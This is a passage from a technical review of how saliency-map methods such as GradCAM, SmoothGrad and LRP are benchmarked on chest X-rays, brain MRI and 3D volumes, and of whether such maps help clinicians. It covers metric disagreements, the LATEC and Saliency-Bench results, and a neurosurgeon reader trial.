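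LRP's positive-only rules and Guided Backpropagation plausibly have a large $B$, because both failed Sixt and colleagues' tests of whether a method depends on a network's later layers. Eitel and Ritter don't state which LRP rule they used, but it was presumably not the basic rule throughout, since that would have given nearly the same maps as Input × Gradient. They also report that almost all the average maps from Guided Backpropagation highlighted the edges of the brain, although those maps differed in the hippocampus. At least in this case, the consistent edges were less informative than the hippocampus, where the maps varied.

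In Siegel and colleagues' maps of multiple sclerosis patients, LRP and SmoothGrad gave conflicting results, and each method gave the same result again with a second network. Stability therefore does not always show which method is right. In the main benchmark, LRP's false positives also remained in maps averaged over many people, so they are not random noise that differs from scan to scan.

A method can be faithful even if its maps change from one training run to the next. If a network needs only 100 of 1,000 equally useful voxels, each training run may use a different 100. Two random choices would share only about 10 voxels, so faithful maps of the two networks would hardly overlap. Eitel and Ritter think the variation in their maps probably arises because the networks found different solutions, but they still prefer methods that reduce it. That preference makes sense for a researcher studying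 the disease, but less so for someone checking the one network that a hospital will use.

Networks with similar accuracy can work in different ways. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained one network on scans without the skull and another on whole scans, with an extra penalty if LRP scores fell outside the brain. The networks reached 77 and 76 percent accuracy. The LRP maps suggested that the first relied more on the outline and volume of the brain, and the second more on the basal ganglia, a group of deep nuclei where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease. These maps were made with the z-plus rule, one of the rules in doubt here, and the penalty had trained the second network to produce tidier LRP maps. Still, the patterns differed clearly enough to show that similar accuracy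 is no reason to expect similar maps. When Tinauer and colleagues aligned the first network's maps to a common template, the differences between its groups of maps disappeared, so preparing maps for comparison can make them look more alike.

One remedy is to separate what is common to all people from what is specific to one person. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, did this for a model that predicts cognitive test scores from the fMRI scans of 875 people in ADNI. They kept the trained model fixed and measured how much each functional network, a set of brain regions that are active together, contributed to a person's prediction. For 74 people with repeat scans, usually about two years apart, they checked whether the pattern returned, then repeated the comparison after shuffling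 the people. They found a strong pattern shared across the population and a modest part specific to the person. A researcher who correlated two scans of the same person without this control would mistake much of the shared pattern for individual reliability.

The shared pattern isn't necessarily an error, because the model may rely on the same brain networks in everyone. Researchers need targets with a reliable mask to measure how much of a stable map is error. Siegel and colleagues could train each of their models from ten random starts and compute both the robustness score and the RMA for the same maps. If LRP scored higher than SmoothGrad on robustness and lower on RMA, its maps would be wrong in similar ways from run to run. If its distant false positives instead varied between runs, averaging the maps over several runs would remove many of them.

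## Chest X-rays and brain tumours: findings that look like objects

If GradCAM does badly on brain scans because it needs large objects, it should keep its high ranking on medical images with large, clearly bounded targets. Chest X-rays and brain tumour scans both contain such targets, but the results on them only partly support this explanation.

### Seven methods against radiologists

Researchers tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They trained three types of convolutional network to recognise ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and small lung lesions. They compared seven attribution methods: GradCAM, the related GradCAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LRP, and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined the findings in 668 test images, and three others outlined them again to provide a human score.

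The study measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. It also measured the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's highest pixel lies inside the outline.

GradCAM on a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, but its average IoU was 24 percent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 percent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 percent for IoU and 66 percent for hit rate. For consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung, GradCAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. This is probably because radiologists disagree about where a consolidation ends, since GradCAM didn't significantly beat them on hit rate for any finding.

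GradCAM kept its lead over the other methods, including DeepLift, which had done well on the UK Biobank scans. However, the study did not include SmoothGrad, and the hit rate favours smooth maps. Noise probably affects the hit rate more than IoU, because one stray pixel can decide the result. But the researchers blurred the noisier maps only before computing IoU, not before looking for the highest pixel, because they reasoned that noise doesn't matter when only one pixel counts.

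### The effect of size and shape

The CheXpert researchers also measured the size and shape of each finding. They rescaled each feature from 0 to 1 within each type of finding and fitted a separate regression for each feature. GradCAM's predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest examples than for the smallest. It was 0.43 lower for the most elongated examples than for the most compact, and 0.26 lower for the least rectangular than for the most rectangular. The number of separate patches made no clear difference.

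Part of the size effect comes from the measure. If a map always highlights a blob covering 10 percent of the picture, a lesion inside the blob that covers 1 percent of the picture gives an IoU of 0.1, and one that covers 8 percent gives 0.8. Hit rates also favour large targets, because a random point is more likely to land in one. But the size effect is at least partly real, because large targets make the task easier for radiologists too, and GradCAM still fell furthest short of radiologists on small and complicated findings.

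Support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, are the most instructive case. They are manufactured objects, many with sharp, bright borders. The network recognised them very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but GradCAM's hit rate was only 0.36 and its IoU 0.16. Evidently, being a distinct object with strong contrast is not enough for a finding to be located well. Many of these devices are long and thin, and GradCAM's grid turns a thin line into a wide band. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a transformer for locating findings on chest X-rays, also describes GradCAM's maps as often large and regular in shape, which makes them less precise on irregular or multiple lesions.

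A faithful map may also score poorly because the network relied on something else, and the CheXpert researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Pneumothorax and pneumonia

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods, including GradCAM and SmoothGrad, on two collections of chest X-rays. In one collection, radiologists had outlined pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and in the other they had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. The boxes are easier for a saliency map to match because they are simpler shapes and include some healthy tissue.

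The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map highlights. The curve plots precision against recall as the cutoff for "highlighted" changes. Unlike RMA, AUPRC rewards a map for covering the whole target.

Arun and colleagues added a baseline that averages all masks in the training and validation data, using neither a network nor the patient's X-ray. It scored 0.142 on pneumothorax and 0.465 on pneumonia. Of the attribution methods, only XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over image regions, did significantly better, with 0.224 and 0.519. GradCAM was the second-best attribution method on pneumonia but scored below the average mask. Networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.404 and 0.596.

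The paper's supplement gives a second measure, an AUROC that compares the scores of pixels inside the mask with those of pixels outside it.

| Map | Pneumothorax, outlines | Pneumonia, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| XRAI | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Average mask | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GradCAM | 0.65 | 0.81 |

GradCAM was well ahead of SmoothGrad on pneumonia and slightly behind on pneumothorax, which often forms a thin rim around the lung, as the explanation based on size and shape predicts. But the difference on pneumothorax is small compared with the variation between patients, and the AUPRC results differ. On that metric, SmoothGrad was significantly worse than the average mask for pneumothorax, while GradCAM was not.

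SmoothGrad did so badly on pneumonia that its maps matched the boxes better for an untrained network than for the trained one. This is hard to reconcile with its success on the brain scans in Siegel and colleagues' study. A possible explanation is that the pneumonia network was a classifier accurate enough (AUROC 0.94) for its output to level off in clear cases.

### Stable maps that ignore the training

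Arun and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and measured how similar the maps stayed to the originals. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. A method passed if the final map was less similar to the original than maps of two different patients usually are to each other.

GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM passed on both collections, though GradCAM barely passed on pneumothorax, with a similarity of 0.430, just under the threshold of 0.435. SmoothGrad passed only on pneumonia. XRAI was the best at locating both diseases but failed on both collections.

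XRAI also gave the most repeatable maps. For pneumothorax, the maps from two separately trained networks had a similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.18 for SmoothGrad. But a trained network's map was even more similar, at 0.81, to the map from the same network with random weights. XRAI builds its maps from image regions that stay the same when the weights change, so much of the similarity between trained networks has nothing to do with training.

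XRAI may therefore localise well partly because of the outlines already visible in the X-ray. The average mask's strong result also suggests that a map can score well without much information about the network, because chest X-rays, like registered brain scans, show the same anatomy in roughly the same place.

### The same question at three hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria returned to the CheXpert benchmark with newly trained networks. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

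On the 520 findings that radiologists had also located, GradCAM's hit rate was 0.58 for the DenseNet and 0.38 for the transformer, compared with 0.89 for the radiologists. The images and outlines were the same for both networks, so how well GradCAM works depends on more than the target.

The variation between findings was even larger. On the DenseNet, GradCAM located an enlarged heart in 96 percent of the NIH cases with a radiologist's box, but it located thickening of the membrane around the lungs in only 5 percent of the cases from Hanoi. The heart is large, compact and always in about the same place, while the thickened membrane usually forms a thin layer at the lung's edge. The two percentages come from different hospitals, but the contrast agrees with the earlier results on shape.

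Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a map can help a doctor spot a wrong prediction. For each map, they computed the share of the score inside the chest and divided it by the chest's share of the picture. Among findings that the DenseNet reported as present, this ratio separated correct from wrong predictions no better than chance at the NIH and Stanford, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.49. In Hanoi its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the network's own confidence. Adding the ratio to a confidence-based error detector never raised the detector's AUROC by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse.

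The ratio is a crude measure, since a map can stay inside the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. Also, in a DenseNet, as in a ResNet-50, GradCAM's map before the ReLU only divides up the class score, so Chapagai and colleagues don't regard it as independent evidence about the decision.

### Brain tumours on single slices

Tumours are the most object-like targets in brain imaging. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) trained nine types of convolutional network to distinguish gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours. They used 3,064 two-dimensional MRI slices from 233 patients scanned after an injection of contrast agent. The study also covered chest X-rays of people with COVID-19.

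Judged by eye, GradCAM, GradCAM++, XRAI and ScoreCAM produced the most focused maps. ScoreCAM combines feature maps as GradCAM does, but sets their weights from the network's confidence instead of gradients. On these slices, GradCAM did about as well as its reputation from photographs suggests.

Brima and Atemkeng added a numerical test that works like deletion in reverse. They started with a completely blurred image, restored the pixels with the highest scores first, and tracked how the network's accuracy and its probability for the correct class recovered. ScoreCAM and XRAI did particularly well overall, but random masks sometimes beat established methods when recovery was measured by the probability.

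One possible reason is that a focused map restores only the tumour, whereas random pixels restore a rough version of the whole slice. The tumour's surroundings can help with this task, because pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain and meningiomas in the membranes around it. The altered images also differ from the training data, as in deletion tests. A method's score on this test, even one below that of random pixels, therefore isn't strong evidence of its quality.

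### When a map must show which scan mattered

Radiologists rarely judge a tumour from one type of MRI. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, used four scans per patient: T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. A three-dimensional network classified gliomas as lower or high grade with 88 percent accuracy. One of the six neurosurgeons who took part described spending about 90 percent of the reading time on the contrast-enhanced T1 scan.

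A useful map should therefore show both where the evidence is and which scan contains it. Jin and colleagues estimated each scan type's importance with the Shapley value, the average change in accuracy from adding that scan type to every possible combination of the others. They then defined modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), which amounts to a weighted average of RMAs:

$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,\text{RMA}_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

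Here $\varphi_m$ is the importance of scan type $m$, and $\text{RMA}_m$ is the share of the map's score on that scan type that falls inside the tumour. If the contrast-enhanced T1 scan has an importance of 0.8 and FLAIR has 0.2, a map with RMAs of 0.6 and 0.1 on these scans gets an MSFI of 0.50. Swapping the RMAs lowers the MSFI to 0.20.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 methods on the real scans. They also made artificial two-dimensional slices in which the network had to tell round tumours from irregular ones. The network demonstrably relied on the contrast-enhanced T1 scan for this task. The table shows five of the methods. The removal score is the extra drop in accuracy from deleting the highest-scoring voxels instead of random ones.

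| Method | MSFI, real scans | RMA, real scans | MSFI, artificial slices | Removal score | Neurosurgeons' rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| GradCAM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

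GradCAM had the lowest MSFI of the 16 methods on both sets of images, and the lowest rating from the neurosurgeons. DeepLift and Input × Gradient did well on the real scans, as they did on UK Biobank. SmoothGrad got the highest rating but a low MSFI, and it almost entirely missed the artificial tumours. The neurosurgeons agreed poorly with one another, so small differences in rating are unreliable.

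### Why a large target did not help GradCAM

GradCAM produces only one map for all four scans because the network's first layer combines them, so it can't show which scan mattered. That is a serious limitation in practice, but it doesn't explain the low MSFI. If the map and the tumour outline are the same for every scan type, all four RMAs are equal, so the weights make no difference and MSFI equals the ordinary RMA, which was 0.02.

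Target size doesn't explain the score either. A glioma of 100 cubic centimetres would have about 25 times the volume of the caudate on one side. It would fill 1.1 percent of the scan's 240 by 240 by 155 voxels, so a uniform map would have an RMA of about 0.011, and 0.02 is hardly better. A blurred map centred on a tumour of that size should score far higher.

The third dimension also cannot be the only cause, because GradCAM failed just as badly on the artificial slices. Jin and colleagues used a two-dimensional DenseNet-121 for those slices, the same design on which GradCAM had performed best for chest X-rays.

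Whether the network has to detect the target or judge a property of it may matter more. A network that looks for pneumonia has to detect something that is absent from many X-rays. A last-layer pattern that responds only where the disease is present would work well for this, and GradCAM would highlight it. In the glioma task, every scan contains a tumour, and the network has to judge a property of it. The evidence might be the texture of the rim, the shape of the border or the swelling around it, and the task does not particularly require the last layer to keep that evidence in the cell above the tumour. The same is true of the UK Biobank tasks, where every scan contains a putamen.

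| | Chest X-rays | Tumour slices | Gliomas | UK Biobank regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | From small lesions to the whole heart | Whole tumour | Whole tumour | One brain region |
| Contrast | Varies, with overlapping structures | Often high, with contrast agent | Often high on some scan types | Low for the deep nuclei |
| Input | 2D | 2D | 3D (artificial slices 2D) | 3D |
| Question | Is the finding present? | Which of three tumours? | Which grade? (artificial: which shape?) | How large, thick or bright? |
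| Target in every image? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GradCAM | Best of seven methods, below radiologists | Focused maps, judged by eye | Last of 16 methods | Poor and erratic |

The tumour slices in Brima and Atemkeng's study are the exception, because every slice has a tumour and GradCAM still highlighted it. But their task may be closer to detection than it looks, because a mass at the base of the brain is itself good evidence for a pituitary tumour.

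No study has tested this idea directly. Researchers could add healthy scans to the glioma collection and train the same network twice, once to detect a tumour and once to grade it. If GradCAM located the tumour only in the detection task, the difference could not be due to size, contrast or the number of dimensions.

### The target as the unit of comparison

"Medical images" and "brain scans" are thus probably the wrong categories for predicting whether a ranking will transfer. GradCAM's hit rate differs more between two findings on chest X-rays than its average hit rate differs between hospitals. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 13 attribution methods in retinal imaging, in which 14 clinicians rated the maps. The best method for one retinal disease was not necessarily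 the best for another.

The target's size and compactness, and what the network must determine about it, seem to be better predictors. They are still far from sufficient, because they don't explain why GradCAM usually found the caudate in UK Biobank but never the putamen.

Target size also distorts comparisons between patients. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) compares the share of attribution inside each lesion with the lesion's share of the image, which is the right chance level. But it also reports that the share of attribution inside the lesion was higher in patients whose lesions the network outlined more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 47 patients. Large lesions contain more attribution by chance and are usually easier to outline, so size alone could produce some of that correlation.

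Besides the number of dimensions and the type of task, differences in training and masks also confound the contrast between X-rays and UK Biobank. The X-ray networks of Arun and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, while the UK Biobank networks learned from brain scans alone. The X-ray masks were radiologists' outlines of a pneumothorax, which come with no masking test. Arun and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a pneumothorax from the chest tube, the usual treatment, which lies mostly outside the outline. A map that correctly highlighted the tube would therefore score lower than a GradCAM map with a blob over the lung.

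## LATEC: seventeen methods on photographs, retinal scans and 3D volumes

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that applies the same 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to several kinds of image. Its results help separate the effect of the images from the effect of the metric.

LATEC has nine datasets, three of each kind:

- images: ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and satellite images
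- volumes: small 3D images of adrenal glands, of various organs and of blood vessels
- point clouds: sets of points that outline faces and everyday objects

Klein and colleagues used two convolutional networks and one transformer for each dataset. Three of the methods work only on transformers, and the team left out GradCAM and related methods for point clouds. That left 378 combinations of dataset, network and method, or 7,560 when each is paired with the 20 metrics.

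Every task in LATEC is a classification, and Klein and colleagues kept only the positive scores of every map. LATEC's datasets therefore don't differ in the type of task or the treatment of negative scores, which were two of the differences between the photographs and brain scans in Siegel and colleagues' study.

### From scores to ranks

Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, mostly by removing or adding parts of the image and recording the network's output. Six measure robustness, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, and three measure complexity, which is how widely a map spreads its scores.

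The metrics have different units, so averaging raw scores across them would mean little. For each metric, Klein and colleagues scored 50 examples per dataset, took the median for each dataset and network, averaged these medians, and then ranked the methods. On images, GradCAM's ranks under the eleven faithfulness metrics are 9, 7, 4, 11, 10, 11, 12, 3, 4, 12 and 5, which average 8.0.

A method that every metric ranks eighth has the same average, so Klein and colleagues also looked at the spread. If a metric ranked $n$ methods at random, the variance of a method's place would be

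$$\sigma^2_{\text{random}} = \frac{n^2-1}{12}$$

Random ranks among 17 methods would have a variance of 24, while GradCAM's eleven ranks have a variance of about 11. Levene's test is a standard way to check whether such a difference in spread is larger than chance would usually produce. Klein and colleagues ran it for each method on every dataset and network, with a significance level of 0.1, so about one in ten sets of random ranks would also count as significant.

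On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods:

- Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images (Clark and colleagues call it Gradient SHAP)
- DeepLift SHAP, which does the same for DeepLift
- Kernel SHAP, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for partly hidden images

For Input × Gradient, DeepLift, occlusion and ScoreCAM, only about 27 percent of the tests passed. That is more than expected by chance, but a different metric may well give these methods different ranks.

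Kernel SHAP passes the test because nearly all the metrics rank it near the bottom, so agreement doesn't show that a method is good. It doesn't show that the metrics are right either. The three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly, but they treat each pixel separately, so they rate GradCAM's smooth blobs as more complex than LRP's scattered dots. Klein and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and suspect that the metrics don't suit large images.

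A failed test is weak evidence too, because with eleven ranks or fewer it can easily miss moderate agreement.

### Images and volumes side by side

The table shows each method's average rank for faithfulness across all networks, where lower is better. The last two columns show each method's place among the 14 that work on convolutional networks, with half places for ties.

| Method | Average rank, images | Average rank, volumes | Place on convolutional networks, images | Place on convolutional networks, volumes |
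|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 7.1 | 5.8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| GradCAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | 3 | 14 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12 |

On convolutional networks, GradCAM falls from third to last and Input × Gradient rises from tenth to near the top. This resembles part of the reversal that Siegel and colleagues found, and it happened without regression, masks or a change in how negative scores were treated.

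The ranking as a whole doesn't reverse between images and volumes. Across all 17 methods and all networks, the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

LRP already does badly on images in LATEC, so its ranking doesn't reverse. Siegel and colleagues found that LRP did well on photographs, but they scored it against object outlines, whereas LATEC scores it mostly by changing the image and watching the output. LRP's good rank on photographs may therefore depend on the use of outlines. The two studies also used different versions of LRP. Klein and colleagues, in LATEC, used the epsilon rule in the linear layers of the convolutional networks and the gamma rule in most others. They think LRP scored poorly because it highlights very few inputs and misses others that matter.

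In the volume results, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, and that ranking largely follows the order in which the table lists them. LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, Input × Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM rank third to eighth, in that order. This pattern, which isn't visible in the averages, looks more like tied scores or an error than a measurement.

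Without these three metrics, GradCAM's average goes from 8.5 on images to 14.6 on volumes, the worst of all 17 methods. LRP stays at about 12 on both, and Input × Gradient improves from 7.3 to 5.8. GradCAM ranks lower on volumes than on images under all eight remaining metrics.

GradCAM's results on volumes may depend on its settings, though. Klein and colleagues describe its volume maps as blocky and less focused, and advise against using the method on volumes. They attribute the problem to less accurate features in the 3D networks and to the enlargement of a coarse grid. But they also took the feature maps from an earlier layer in the 3D convolutional networks than in the ResNet-50 for images, and enlarged them by copying the nearest cell instead of interpolating smoothly. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that GradCAM gets worse in earlier layers.

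The volumes also represent brain scans poorly. Each has 21,952 voxels (28 per side), about 330 times fewer than a registered brain scan. The adrenal volumes are almost black-and-white shapes, without the faint contrasts that make the deep nuclei hard to find, so LATEC can't test the claim that LRP fails on structures without clear edges. It can show that a third dimension makes GradCAM perform worse, at least with these settings.

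### Photographs, retinas and satellites

Klein and colleagues found that the ranking differed only slightly between datasets of the same kind. Researchers who moved from ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects to retinal scans would choose roughly the same methods. For these metrics, the number of dimensions in the data affected the ranking more than whether the image was medical.

This is evidence against a broad version of domain mismatch, in which any medical image would change the ranking. It is weaker evidence against the narrower version that Siegel and colleagues propose. The networks classified the retinal scans with more than 99 percent accuracy, so the relevant signs were probably easy to see.

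GradCAM and its relatives were more sensitive to the choice of network than most other methods. Klein and colleagues suggest that different networks represent different things in their last layers. This is consistent with the gap Chapagai and colleagues found between a DenseNet and a transformer on the same X-rays.

### A limited test of SmoothGrad

Klein and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which isn't one of the 17 methods, in a side experiment. They averaged the maps of five other methods over noisy copies of an image and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. The average faithfulness score changed by less than 0.01 for four of the methods and fell from 0.42 to 0.35 for DeepLift, with about two thirds of that drop coming from a single metric. Only complexity improved clearly, for three of the five methods.

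This result does not necessarily contradict SmoothGrad's success on UK Biobank, because the two studies smoothed different methods. Siegel and colleagues averaged plain gradients, whereas the five methods smoothed here were Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLift and DeepLift SHAP. Several of these already average over many inputs, which leaves less noise to remove. LATEC's smoothing experiment also used only images, so it has no result on volumes for SmoothGrad, the method that gained most in the original reversal. Plain gradients without smoothing ranked in the lower half on both images and volumes.

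### Photographs and CT slices with annotated masks

LATEC has no masks or other ground truth, so it compares methods without showing whether any is correct. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first posted in 2023, supplies masks for eight datasets and applies one procedure to them all. Five datasets contain photographs of people, scenes, pets, actions and objects, one contains X-rays of luggage, and two contain CT slices of lungs and pancreases.

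The benchmark tests GradCAM, GradCAM++, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, occlusion and RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and averages the effects. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap (IoU), hit rate and insertion. Insertion is the reverse of deletion and adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those that have the highest scores.

The methods' ranking by overlap changes little between photographs and CT slices. GradCAM ranks last or next to last on all eight datasets, with both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19. Zhang and colleagues write that GradCAM tends to do better than the other methods on the lung and pancreas slices, but it ranks last in overlap on both in their results table.

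The choice of measure has a much larger effect. The table compares GradCAM and Input × Gradient on the same maps from the ResNet-18. The counts for the VGG-19 are identical.

| Measure | Datasets where GradCAM scores higher | Datasets where Input × Gradient scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 3 | 5 |
| Insertion | 6 | 2 |

GradCAM probably scores better on insertion because its smooth blob reveals a connected piece of the image, which a network can recognise more easily than scattered pixels. If one researcher scored photographs by insertion and another scored CT slices by overlap, the ranking of the two methods would reverse because of the change in metric rather than the images.

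The stable order by overlap deserves some caution. On four of the eight datasets, the ResNet-18 scores rise in exactly the order the table lists the methods, so it would be worth rerunning the code before relying on them. The pancreas collection has only 361 scans, and the healthy ones come from a different source than those with tumours, so a network could learn to recognise the source instead of the tumour. Both medical sets use single slices, so they can't show the effect of a third dimension.

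### How much of a reversal the metric can produce

Klein and colleagues summarise 18 earlier studies that compared explanation methods on images. GradCAM did well in some and poorly in others. Most methods appear in only a few of the studies, and Expected Gradients, which did best overall in LATEC, appears in none. The studies typically use one or two metrics for each criterion, and some rely only on visual inspection of the maps.

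LATEC's own results show how such contradictions can arise when studies use different metrics. On images, GradCAM ranks third of 17 on IROF, which removes whole segments of the image, but twelfth on deletion. Rankings can differ even more between robustness metrics. On volumes, LRP ranks first on one, second on another and last on three others.

Changing the metric can also reverse almost the whole ranking. One of LATEC's metrics, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels and fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels. Another, sufficiency, measures whether images with similar maps get the same prediction. On images, the rankings of the 17 methods under ROAD and sufficiency have a correlation of about −0.75. LRP ranks sixteenth under ROAD and first under sufficiency, with the same images, networks and maps. Most pairs of metrics agree better than these two. On volumes,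 a method's rank across the faithfulness metrics had an average standard deviation of 3.1 to 3.4 for the two convolutional networks, compared with 4.0 for random ranks.

The same metric can behave differently in two domains if researchers have to adapt it. When Klein and colleagues moved from images to volumes, they changed what replaces the removed parts in some metrics. The table compares two metrics where the replacement stayed the same with two where it changed. The last column gives the rank correlation between the method rankings for images and volumes.

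| Metric | Replacement, images | Replacement, volumes | GradCAM's place | Input × Gradient's place | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Baseline value | Baseline value | 12 → 16 | 5 → 3 | At least 0.5 |
| Region perturbation | Random values | Random values | 10 → 13 | 7 → 10 | About 0.5 |
| IROF | Average colour | Black | 3 → 14 | 8 → 7 | About −0.4 |
| ROAD | Noisy estimate from neighbours | Pure noise | 4 → 15 | 15 → 2 | About −0.75 |

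The ranking largely transfers to volumes if judged only by deletion, but reverses if judged only by ROAD. Four metrics are too few to prove that the replacement causes this difference, since the metrics also differ in other ways. Klein and colleagues could check this by filling the gaps in the images with pure noise too.

Siegel and colleagues used RMA for both photographs and brain scans, but their scoring differed in other ways, such as the kind of mask. These differences are larger than a change in how removed pixels are filled. They could therefore account for much of LRP's change of rank, especially as LRP didn't reverse in LATEC. They are a weaker explanation for GradCAM, which lost places on volumes under all eight usable faithfulness metrics.

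## What must be shown before a map is used on patients

A map can describe a network correctly without helping the doctor who reads it. Benchmarks so far have compared maps with masks, with earlier research or with the effect of deleting voxels. To find out whether a map improves a diagnosis, researchers have to give it to doctors and record their decisions.

### A trial with 35 neurosurgeons

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) did this with SmoothGrad. The study asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to read brain scans from 25 patients with gliomas and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma.

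For each patient, the doctors first gave their own answer. They could revise it after seeing a network's prediction, and again after seeing the SmoothGrad map. The network was right about 22 of the 25 patients, or 88 percent. Jin and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it best reflected the network's decisions in their tests.

| Stage | Average accuracy | Answers changed | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
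|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 82.5% | – | – | – |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 36 | 8 |
| With the prediction and the map | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 9 | 4 |

The prediction clearly helped (p = 0.002), but the further gain of 0.8 points with the map could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Of the 13 changes that doctors made after seeing the map, 4 (31 percent) were wrong, compared with 18 percent after the prediction. With so few changes, the true share after the map could plausibly be between about 9 and 61 percent, so the trial doesn't show that maps mislead doctors more often than predictions do.

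The cases where the network was wrong are more informative, because a map should help doctors notice such errors. In the 89 readings of these cases, doctors gave the same wrong answer as the network 47 times after seeing its prediction. This fell to 46 after they saw the map, because they corrected three answers but made two new mistakes.

### Why the maps added so little

The trial may have missed a benefit of the map because every doctor saw it last, after answering twice, and people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of the map. The trial also had no radiologists, and the doctors knew nothing about the patients beyond the scans.

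The maps may also have been imprecise. In Jin, Li and Hamarneh's comparison of 16 methods on glioma scans, only 16 percent of SmoothGrad's score fell inside the tumour. A map that localized the tumour better might have helped more.

But the doctors' comments suggest that better localization wouldn't be enough, because a map shows where something is without identifying what is there. One doctor wondered whether a highlighted area represented dead tissue, but noticed that the map hadn't highlighted a larger area of dead tissue. Others wanted to know why areas outside the tumour were highlighted.

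The doctors also rated how well each map matched their own judgement, and the average was 6.1 out of 10. In Jin and colleagues' four example maps, one for a wrong prediction got 6.7 and one for a correct prediction got 3.1. A doctor who trusted the more convincing map would have trusted the wrong prediction, although Jin and colleagues say that patient's recorded grade is uncertain.

### What doctors report and what they decide

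Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, most often GradCAM, and only four used SmoothGrad. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly, across all types of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
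|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of positive results for decisions is too high, which makes them look almost as good as the results for trust. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeon trial as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent. Elsewhere in their review, they note that nearly all of that rise came before the doctors saw a map.

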